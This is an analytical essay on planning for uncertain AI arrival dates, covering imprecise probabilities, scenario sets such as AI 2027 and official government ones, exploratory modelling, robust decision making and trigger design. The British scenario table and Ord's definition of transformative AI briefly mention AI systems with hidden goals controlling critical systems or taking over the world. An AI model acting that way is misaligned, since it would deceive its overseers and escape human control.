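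Suppose bet A wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. A person with a single probability of rain will never refuse both, because A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. For someone whose range is 10% to 80%, A's expected value lies between −$5 and $12.50, and B's between −$7.50 and $10. If they may refuse any bet whose expected value could be negative, they may refuse both and give up the certain $5. They could avoid this by always betting as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%, but Elga objects that evidence too vague to justify a precise probability cannot justify a precise price for a bet either.

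Chandler and others found a rule for choosing with ranges of probabilities that forbids refusing both of Elga's bets. Chandler presents it in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Elga acknowledged it in his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. The rule has odd results in other cases. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga demands too much, and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. It also points out that his reasoning would count equally against anyone who finds two goods impossible to compare.

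So Elga has not shown that ranges of probabilities are irrational, but they leave some choices undecided. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that people may have no idea whether their decisions make the distant future better or worse. An Effective Altruism Forum post, also called *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, rejects this worry because it depends on ranges. For decisions with nearer-term effects, an analyst can use rules that need no single probability to look for options that do well across the whole range.

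### HLMI by 2040, reported in three ways

Suppose three analysts have the same evidence about the chance of HLMI by 2040. The 2024 ESPAI gives slightly under 50%. LEAP's forecasts imply about 20% by 2039 for an AGI that is mostly easier to build than HLMI, though a majority of the panel must also recognise it. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect much faster progress. Suppose also that the government is considering a retraining programme that would save $100 million if HLMI arrives by 2040 and nothing otherwise. If the programme costs $10 million, it pays when the chance of HLMI by 2040 is above 10%. If it costs $40 million, the chance must be above 40%. The figures in the table are invented.

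| Approach | What the analyst reports | At $10 million | At $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 45%, with the inputs and their weights | Worth it | Worth it |
| Range | 20% to 75%, with the assumptions behind each end | Worth it | Undetermined |
| No probability of HLMI | Measured trends, forecasts of narrower milestones and a list of what experts dispute | Needs other grounds | Needs other grounds |

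The last row applies Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning more strictly than they might themselves. They support forecasting milestones, though they think the milestones are poorly defined, and they would ask for less justification when a policy only prepares for economic disruption. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought were a poor test of whether AI could replace workers. HLMI has a broader definition, but it may be hard to tell when a machine meets it.

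Some of the disagreement is only about how to communicate estimates. If the first analyst adds that reasonable inputs give anything from 20% to 75%, readers learn nearly as much as they do from the range. A number without that context can mislead them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of disaster from AI at only 15%, which bewildered experts.

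Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence for a disaster is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much they do not know. In a hypothetical example, one expert answers 0.05%, 0.15% and 99.8%, and another answers 0.05%, 49.95% and 50%. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for a disaster by the total evidence on both sides, which gives 25% for the first expert and 0.1% for the second. The experts agree about the evidence for a disaster, but differ about the evidence against it and about how much they do not know. Lohn warns that such answers would be as hard to get right as probabilities.

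The analysts disagree when the programme costs $40 million. The first recommends it because 45% is above the break-even chance of 40%. The second thinks the evidence does not settle the matter. A discount to $39 million would not change that, because the break-even chance would be 39%, still well inside the second analyst's range. The same discount would decide the matter for someone whose single estimate was exactly 40%.

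They may also disagree about who has to produce the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict AI, and recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay replied that policies should also help if the risk is high, and that if forecasts are this unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own prediction that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A range shows how little both sides know, but people still have to decide whether a company should lose the right to release a model because of a danger nobody can reliably estimate, or whether the public should bear that danger until somebody can.

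## Scenarios written by analysts

A scenario is an internally consistent description of one way the future could go, such as "AI progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, and most people keep their jobs." People who can't agree on how likely an outcome is can still describe how it might come about and decide what they would do if it did. A scenario becomes a forecast that people can score only when someone says how likely it is.

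Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, began the practice of writing scenarios in the 1950s. He wrote imaginary sequences of events leading to nuclear war so that military planners would think through a kind of war that nobody had fought. Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell. At the time, oil companies planned mainly by projecting past growth forward, and they expected oil to stay cheap. Wack's team asked what the producing countries wanted, and noticed that some already earned more than they could spend and had little reason to keep increasing production. In 1972 the team showed Shell's managers scenarios in which producers held back supply and the price jumped. It also showed them that oil would stay cheap only if several unlikely things happened together.

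In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies during a war with Israel, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. The scenarios included a reason for the price to jump, but not the date of the war that triggered it. In a 1985 article, Wack wrote that Shell's managers understood the change sooner than their competitors and adjusted their investments faster. But he had run the exercise himself, and nobody can know what Shell would have done without it.

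### Choosing and combining drivers

A simple way to build a set of scenarios is to choose two uncertain drivers, take two values of each and write a story for each of the four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) considers progress in AI and trends in talent. For example, AI progress could be fast or slow and the workforce prepared or unprepared, which gives four possible futures.

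A grid also shows interactions between drivers that an analyst could miss by considering each one separately. The research group Convergence Analysis combined three possibilities for the arrival of AGI (in about 5 years, in about 20, or no change from business as usual) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Someone who prefers AGI in 20 years to AGI in 5 might change their mind if safety turned out to be easy.

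Two drivers leave out a great deal. General morphological analysis allows for more. The analyst lists several values for each driver, decides which pairs of values contradict each other, and removes every combination that contains such a pair. Here is an invented example for 2035 with three drivers:

- Progress in AI slows, continues or accelerates.
- One developer is far ahead, several are level, or anyone can download the best models.
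- AI displaces few workers, some workers or most workers.

There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Suppose the analyst rules out slow progress with most workers displaced, because AI would not be capable enough. The analyst also rules out slow progress with one developer far ahead, because rivals would catch up. Both exclusions affect only the nine combinations with slow progress.

| If progress slows | Few displaced | Some displaced | Most displaced |
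|---|---|---|---|
| One developer far ahead | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Several level | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Anyone can download the best | Kept | Kept | Removed |

Each of the two rules excludes three of the 27 combinations. One combination breaks both rules, so five are excluded and 22 remain. All five have slow progress, so the share of combinations with slow progress falls from 9 in 27 to 4 in 22, even though the analyst has learned nothing about whether progress will slow.

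Checking pairs saves a lot of work when there are many drivers. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 drivers and 47 values, which produce 15,116,544 combinations but only about a thousand pairs. The researchers used a survey of experts to find four scenarios that represented clusters of expert opinion. Convergence Analysis points out that the scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' predictions.

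Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, used morphological analysis to build five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They began with 25 drivers and kept nine, dropping those they considered mainly causes or consequences of the others. Job losses, for example, depend largely on what AI can do. Each driver could be yes or no, which makes 512 combinations. The four exclusions they list would leave 210 of these. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types of future and revised these with advice from 20 experts.

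The Centre for Future Generations also excluded some futures that involved no contradiction, in which anyone can download powerful models but large-scale misuse does not follow. It considered these futures less useful to policymakers, though not unlikely. Its description of the method appears to list the wrong combination for this exclusion, pairing powerful open models with inadequate safeguards instead of adequate ones.

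The Centre decided against giving its scenarios probabilities, but people can still compare the scenarios with events. It estimated how AI would score on RE-Bench, a machine learning test. The score was 0.75 in 2024, and the Centre assumed it would rise by about 0.05 to 0.1 a year in slow scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 a year in faster ones. In the fastest scenario, it would reach 1.21 by the end of 2025. The actual score was 1.13, closest to the fastest scenario. One test is weak evidence for a whole scenario, but this result makes the slow scenarios somewhat less plausible.

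### Official scenario sets

Britain's Government Office for Science developed a set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. With help from more than 70 experts, the office chose five drivers that were both important and uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Two extreme values for each driver gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely.

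The updated set, Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), treats job losses as a sixth driver, separate from adoption.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little economic growth from AI; job losses limited to some sectors |
| Open Frontier | The same | Many competing developers; widespread malicious use |
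| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Economic boom; people still supervise most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Widespread job losses; profits go mostly abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Rapid growth; AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely the scenarios are. It also assumes no new action by the British government, so that officials can test policies against each future. The scenarios can overlap or follow one another, so they would have to be redefined before anyone could give them probabilities that add up to 100%. The Office added Augmented Growth partly to balance risks with opportunities. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but it is not evidence that a boom has become more likely. The Office generally assumes that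 more capable AI leads to more adoption, but acknowledges that law, culture or high costs could prevent this. A department that used only these five scenarios might therefore never plan for very capable AI that few organisations use.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) built four scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts and extended measured trends. In the accelerating scenario, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, the same assumption that the *AI 2027* timelines model used for its accelerating curve.

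The OECD offers the scenarios as a baseline for studying AI's effects. Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities because they thought the evidence could not rule out any of the four. The experts' expectations for 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, though they all considered a wide range plausible. The same range appears in the second *International AI Safety Report*, but this is not independent support, because Bengio and colleagues drew on the OECD's work and seven of the OECD's nine interviewees either chaired the safety report or were senior advisers to it.

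Such scenarios can go out of date quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their stalled scenario AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was at that cutoff. AI has since become much better at long software tasks, so progress did not stall at that level, although it could still stall at a higher one. In the British set, published eight months after the OECD's cutoff, even the lowest level of capability is substantially above that of 2026.

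Other governments have used scenarios for narrower purposes. The office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

### *AI 2027*, a single detailed path

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes in detail the path its researchers thought most likely, with two possible endings, rather than covering a range of futures. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that speeds up AI research, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. During 2027, AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence.

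Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote a similar scenario in 2021 about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the new scenario's co-writers, calls the earlier one a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". That success is encouraging, but people are more likely to remember and promote a scenario that proved accurate than the many that did not.

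The most likely year for an event can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 18% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and smaller chances in later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and a scenario that places the event in 2027 has an 80% chance of being wrong about the year. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out.

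Because the story contains dates and figures, the team can compare it with events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed path that the future might follow.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are following roughly the same path and, if so, estimate how fast they are moving along it.
4. Move the remaining dates earlier or later to match.

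In the scenario, OpenBrain's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI's valuation reached that level in October, six months after publication, so by this measure growth was a third as fast as predicted. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

Across all the measures, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure depends on how the team combines the measures. The team averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The figure also depends on which version of a prediction the team grades. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the team's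 model, but at only 66% of the pace in a graph that was published with *AI 2027* and contained an error.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated a pace of roughly 70% to 90%. To turn this into a new date, the forecaster divides the time each event took in the story by the pace:

new date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the event in the story) / pace

In the story, the move from automated coding to superintelligence starts about 21 months after April 2025 and ends after about 32.

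| Pace | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 70% | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |

The calculation assumes a constant pace. In February the team expected slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, and its dates for the 65% pace, adjusted for this, were mid-2028 to mid-2030. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. An average over the whole period since April 2025 responds slowly to such a change in either direction.

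The story was less accurate about politics than about technology. In its version of mid-2026, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring computing power a high priority. The AI Futures Project concedes that this probably hadn't happened, since it would have heard about it. The story was closer on the technical gap, placing Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, when the gap was about four months in one comparison.

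The story also puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, whereas the team judged the real gap between leading American companies to be two months at most. The team considers its prediction of public attention to AI its biggest error, and this error lowered the average pace. Because the pace of AI progress does not depend directly on public attention, someone who wants only a date could leave this measure out. The team chose the predictions, grades and weights itself, so an independent grader might arrive at a different pace.

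### Believable details

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because the simpler story is true in every future where the detailed one is. But details often make a story more believable. In a 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging the detailed story more probable than the simpler one. In their best-known experiment, people read about Linda, a fictional woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

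Professional forecasters also judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The typical answers were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break and the invasion. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

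A long scenario contains many such details. If a story makes ten claims, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8^10, or 11%. *AI 2027* is therefore unlikely to come true in full. Its error about China does not refute its central claim, since AI could automate AI research without the Chinese government merging any companies. But the vivid events around that claim can mislead readers into finding it more convincing.

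Asking for counts instead of percentages can help. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of people made the mistake when estimating what percentage of people had certain characteristics, but only 25% did when estimating how many people out of 100 had them. Writing several stories is a less reliable remedy. In experiments that Philip Tetlock described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts who worked through detailed scenarios gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Each story seemed more likely once they had imagined it, and they did not lower the probabilities of the others enough to compensate.

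### Evidence that scenarios help

Defenders reply that a scenario can be useful even if it is improbable. Sarma and colleagues compare AI scenarios with military planning for a war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that war without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. The comparison works for cheap preparations, such as deciding who would be in charge in an emergency, but less well when preparing for one future uses up money needed for another. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that if a strategy succeeds in only some scenarios, somebody has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

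Scenarios also expose assumptions. Someone who predicts "AGI by 2030" doesn't have to say how companies, governments and the public would respond, but someone writing a year-by-year story does. Readers can then object to a particular step, as they did when the AI Futures Project graded its own work. Even an improbable story can be useful in this way, provided readers question it.

There is little direct evidence that scenarios lead to better decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its earlier set of scenarios and regularly ask for it, which shows demand but not that any policy turned out better. Shell's experience in 1973 is the most famous success, but it is a single case that people retell because it went well. Experiments can include a comparison group, but they tend to use students and measure something other than how decisions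 turn out. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, found that management students who completed a scenario exercise were less influenced by how a problem was framed and thought more highly of their decisions, though people can be pleased with a decision that later turns out badly.

A government could run a better test by giving some randomly chosen teams a set of scenarios and others the same facts without the stories. Independent reviewers could then compare the teams' plans, and later compare how well they worked. For scenarios about AI in 2030, the first comparison could take months and the second several years. The second would show how the plans worked in only one future, and a plan that prepared well for other possible futures might look like a waste of money.

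## Choosing actions that hold up across many futures

A planner who cannot say which future is likely can still test how a plan would do in each one. Four or five written scenarios allow only that many tests, but a computer model can run thousands, enough to find out which assumptions the plan depends on.

### Exploratory modelling

In April 1982, as a British fleet sailed to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged the colleagues who built combat simulations there to predict how the war would go. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the voyage left plenty of time to run the models. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful that insight could be if nobody could trust the predictions.

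Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, gave the modellers a better defence by distinguishing models that combine existing knowledge to predict a system's behaviour from models that people use to explore what their assumptions imply. He called the second use exploratory modelling. His earlier paper for the US Army, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), explains that each run is an experiment on the model, not a forecast of events.

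One plausible model run is enough to refute the claim that a plan is safe. For example, if an agency plans to review AI once a year, a run in which AI's time horizon doubles every four months shows it growing eightfold between reviews. Runs can also support a plan if the plan works even under assumptions chosen to make it fail. In both cases, the conclusion rests on an argument that people can inspect, and the model supplies only some of the steps.

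Bankes also advises against building one enormous model. He imagines military chiefs commissioning a combat simulation that grows to several million lines of code, until few people can operate it and nobody can fully check it. If no model can be shown to be right, analysts may learn more from several small models with different equations.

Exploratory modelling needs only a plausible range for each input, whereas an ordinary Monte Carlo forecast needs a probability distribution. Modellers often use Latin hypercube sampling to cover these ranges with a limited number of runs. For 1,000 runs, they divide each input's range into 1,000 slices, draw one value from each slice, and combine the values of different inputs at random, using each value once. If they instead drew 1,000 values independently from the whole range, about 37% of the slices would be empty.

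The sample covers what might happen without assuming that every future is equally likely, so a plan that fails in 12% of the runs does not necessarily have a 12% chance of failing. Suppose a modeller lets transformative AI arrive between 1 and 100 years from now. If the modeller spreads the runs evenly over the years, AI arrives within five years in about 4% of them. Spreading them evenly over the logarithm of the years, so that the first ten years get as many runs as the next ninety, raises the share to about 35%. Neither share is a forecast, because both samples cover the same possibilities and differ only in how the modeller spread the runs.

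### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, whose 2003 study defined deep uncertainty, used exploratory modelling in a procedure they called robust decision making. A robust plan does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is not the best plan in any of them. The procedure has five steps:

1. The people involved in a decision list their goals, the actions they could take and the things they do not know, and choose a model that connects them.
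2. Analysts run a proposed plan through the model in thousands of futures and record where it misses its goals.
3. They look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They compare the plan with alternatives, both under those conditions and elsewhere.
5. They revise the plan and test it again.

Planners usually agree on a forecast first and then choose the best plan for it. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. People who will never agree on a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) may still agree that a plan fails if HLMI comes within five years, and that fixing the plan would be cheap.

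The third step is called scenario discovery. An algorithm starts with a "box" that contains all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice off one side, choosing slices so that failures make up a growing share of what is left. The result is a short description such as "transformative AI arrives within six years and hiring specialists takes more than three." Two measures show how good the description is:

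coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

EMA Workbench's software tutorial, *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, gives an example with 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 45/89, or 51%. The box restricts six inputs at once, which makes it hard to explain. A looser box with 100 runs, 70 of them cases of interest, would have a density of 70% and a coverage of 79%. Improving one measure usually worsens the other, so analysts have to decide which box is more useful.

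### Planning for the Colorado River

One of the most extensive applications of the method concerns the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people and 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began a study of whether the river could meet their needs until 2060. They did not know how much the climate would change or how fast demand would grow.

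The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how managers operate the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures. Some sequences came from historical and prehistoric records and others from climate models. The analysts then simulated the river and its 12 main reservoirs month by month. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

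Scenario discovery showed that existing policies would put this goal at risk if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers an acre one foot deep.) The historical record already contained such conditions, so these policies could fail even without a drier climate.

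The states and other interested groups then put together four sets of projects such as desalination, water reuse and conservation. In the simulation, managers watched the river's flow over the previous five years and the levels of two reservoirs. Whenever these fell below preset thresholds, they started the next project on their list. In futures with a declining water supply, the two sets that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A set with more emphasis on the environment cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

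In a 2015 RAND dissertation, Evan Bloom compared these flexible plans with fixed ones. He measured regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. He calculated it as the extra water needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Carrying on as before led to high regret in dry futures, and building everything at once led to high regret in wet ones. The flexible plans were more balanced, although they still led to too little building in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. More sensitive thresholds prevented more failures but made the possible costs vary more.

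Bloom also calculated what someone would have to believe to prefer each approach. If the chance of a severe decline in supply were about 30% or more, probably none of the projects would be enough, and the states would need more drastic changes, such as new water markets. The states went ahead with the projects that carried the least regret. Nobody can yet say whether the river will be better managed as a result, but people with conflicting interests agreed on where their plans were weak.

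### Few applications to AI

Some people have proposed using these methods for AI, but nobody appears to have published a complete analysis of how policies would perform across different arrival dates. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a LessWrong post, suggests exploratory modelling as a way to prepare better for events like the founding of OpenAI, which surprised people worried about AI. It argues that AI governance is too complex for a few written scenarios to cover. Another post, *Rebooting AI Governance*, makes a similar case, arguing that the outcome depends on how technology and society interact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making to governments choosing which emergency capabilities to fund. It would favour capabilities that are useful in many futures and cheap protection against the worst ones. It notes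 that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency already uses scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needs.

The main obstacle to doing the same for AI is building the model. The Colorado analysts had an existing simulation of the reservoirs and long records of the river's flow. An analyst studying AI could start with something like the AI Futures Model and vary its 33 inputs across their plausible ranges. But that model doesn't estimate how much harm AI would do, or how much of that harm a government could prevent by hiring inspectors or passing a law. Analysts would have to add those relationships with little data. They could vary them too, but if the ranges are wide enough, every plan will fail in some futures and succeed in others.

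### Choosing between three plans

We can compare decision rules using a small invented example. A government expects transformative AI in 3, 10 or 40 years. It can prepare fully now, wait, or follow a staged plan, making cheap preparations now and expensive ones when there is evidence that AI is close. The table shows each plan's total loss, which includes the cost of preparing and the damage AI does, with the regret in brackets.

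| Plan | AI in 3 years | AI in 10 years | AI in 40 years | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 20 (0) | 25 (5) | 40 (35) | 35 |
| Wait | 100 (80) | 30 (10) | 5 (0) | 80 |
| Staged plan | 40 (20) | 20 (0) | 12 (7) | 20 |

If AI comes in three years, the smallest possible loss is 20, so a government that waited and lost 100 has a regret of 80. The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the staged plan. Comparing the largest losses would not decide between full preparation and the staged plan, because they have the same largest loss, 40.

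A government willing to use probabilities can calculate each plan's expected loss by multiplying the losses by their chances and adding the results.

| Chance of AI in 3, 10 and 40 years | Prepare fully now | Wait | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 23.5 | 69.5 | 31.2 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 30.0 | 34.0 | 20.8 |
| 2%, 18%, 80% | 36.9 | 11.4 | 14.0 |

Someone confident that AI will come early should prepare now, while someone confident that it will come late should wait. The staged plan is best for the broad distribution in the middle row and is never far from the best elsewhere. It costs 7.7 more than full preparation in the first row and 2.6 more than waiting in the last. Waiting costs 46 more than full preparation in the first row.

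The government can also ask which beliefs would justify each plan, as Bloom did for the river. If the chance of AI in 10 years is 30%, the staged plan has the lowest expected loss as long as the chance of AI in 3 years is between about 3% and 44%. An analyst whose imprecise probability of AI in 3 years is 5% to 40% would not need to narrow it to choose a plan.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but this is also its weakness, because a very unlikely scenario can determine the choice. Suppose we add a scenario in which AI arrives in one year, with losses of 60 under full preparation, 110 under waiting and 100 under the staged plan, which would have barely begun. The staged plan's maximum regret rises to 40, which makes full preparation the minimax-regret choice, even if the chance of AI in one year is one in a million.

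Adding a plan that nobody wants can also change the choice. A crash programme might lose nothing if AI comes in 3 years, but 60 if it comes in 10 and 90 if it comes in 40. Its maximum regret is 85, so it is not chosen. But it lowers the smallest possible loss for AI in 3 years from 20 to 0, which raises the staged plan's maximum regret from 20 to 40. Full preparation still has a maximum regret of 35, so it becomes the choice under the rule. An official who wants full preparation could therefore get it by adding a plan to the list that would never be chosen.

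Satisficing avoids this problem by setting a standard and looking for a plan that meets it in as many futures as possible. If the government can accept a loss of 40, full preparation and the staged plan pass in all three futures. If it can accept only 30, every plan passes in two of the three. If it can accept only 20, the staged plan passes in two and the others in one. The answer depends on the standard. That dependence is reasonable when the standard marks a real threshold, such as the level at which a reservoir can no longer supply a city, but it is harder to justify for AI, where nobody has agreed on how much harm is acceptable.

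Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds also assigns probabilities to them implicitly. If a modeller spreads 1,000 runs evenly over the next hundred years, a plan that fails only when AI arrives within five years will pass about 95% of them. Someone who thinks early arrival has a 20% chance would give the same plan only an 80% chance of success. When a decision depends on the date, it is better to state a broad distribution, calculate expected losses and show how the answer changes with the weights. Regret is still a useful check because it shows how much could be lost if the distribution is wrong.

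### A portfolio for early and late arrival

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for such a broad distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He keeps the range wide because well-informed experts disagree, nobody is in a good position to tell which of them is right, and many of them have broad distributions themselves, even if people quote them as giving a single year.

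Ord calculates that a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo gave AI a 28% chance of matching top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring the other 65% of the distribution.

Experts consider many dates for transformative AI credible, so officials could choose whichever one suits them. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Officials could also wait for the uncertainty to clear up, but it probably won't until transformative AI is about to arrive, when few good options will be left.

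His own answer is a portfolio in which some people work on what would help soon and others on what would take years. Together they can prepare for every possible arrival date, which one person can seldom do. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival, but he suspects that specialists in AI risk put too little into research fields, organisations and training that would help only after five years or more. He is unsure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

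Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. A 20% chance of transformative AI within five years reduces the book's expected value by 20%. If the book would otherwise be twice as valuable as the best quick project, it's still the better choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival.

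The calculation treats a book as worthless if it comes too late and fully valuable if it comes even slightly early, which favors the book. Ord acknowledges that direct work may be worth more now than later because few people currently work on AI safety, and that this advantage sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. The result also depends heavily on the 20% figure. For someone who thinks transformative AI has a 70% chance of arriving within five years, the book keeps only 30% of its value, so its full value would have to be more than three times that of the quick project for it to be the better choice. The argument for slow projects is therefore much weaker for people who share the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts.

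Plans for the late arrival of transformative AI should also allow for the world having changed by then. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may lead the industry and voters may have strong opinions about AI. A policy that helps in one future can backfire in another. American limits on chip exports may slow China if transformative AI arrives soon, but over 13 years they could push China into building a better chip industry of its own.

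### Triggers for changing course

The staged plan in the example works only if the government notices that AI is close and acts in time. An adaptive plan therefore specifies what to do now, what to watch (often called signposts) and which results should lead to further action (triggers).

Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach and distinguish policies that make sense whenever AGI arrives from policies that assume a date. Government experts who can test AI systems would be useful in either case. Strict safety rules in the near future make sense mainly if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers assumes that it is not. They also match the evidence to the policy:

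- Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, before companies release them.
- Help for workers can respond to job losses and wages.
- Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are.

Their suggested triggers include an AI system completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should lead planners to reconsider the assumption that AGI is far off. The second would be hard to apply. The 46% that OpenAI reported for its agents in October is a success rate on tasks of one length that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't show whether AI is close to doing half of all research.

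Sarma and colleagues warn against making triggers automatic. AI has passed professional exams and reached the top of tests designed to last for years, but policy changed little in response. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and when AI crosses it, they argue about what it means. A trigger can start a review instead, but officials may then review the evidence and do nothing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* also recommends that governments agree on signposts in advance and revisit their plans when AI passes them, because otherwise they tend to react to whichever risk has their attention.

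A more serious objection is that triggers may fire too late. If progress is exponential, the latest safe trigger is

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(time needed to respond / doubling time)

Suppose a government wants protections in place before AI's 80% time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of work. It needs 24 months to build them and may lose nine months before it starts, three while somebody measures the new AI system and six while officials decide.

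| Doubling time | Trigger if work starts at once | Trigger with a nine-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 186 hours | 76 hours |
| 4 months | 31 hours | 7 hours |

METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would have passed seven hours by October, so a government with these delays should already have started. A trigger of "several weeks" would come far too late. But if the horizon doubles every seven months, a government that starts at seven hours will finish about two years before it needs to. As with the Colorado River, earlier triggers prevent more failures but waste more money.

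A late trigger can also change which of the three plans is best. The staged plan's loss of 40 if AI comes in three years assumes a timely response. If a late response raises that loss above 55, full preparation becomes the minimax-regret choice. Under the broad distribution of 20%, 40% and 40%, the staged plan has the lowest expected loss until the three-year loss passes 86. The case for a staged plan therefore depends on how fast the government can act as well as on when AI arrives.

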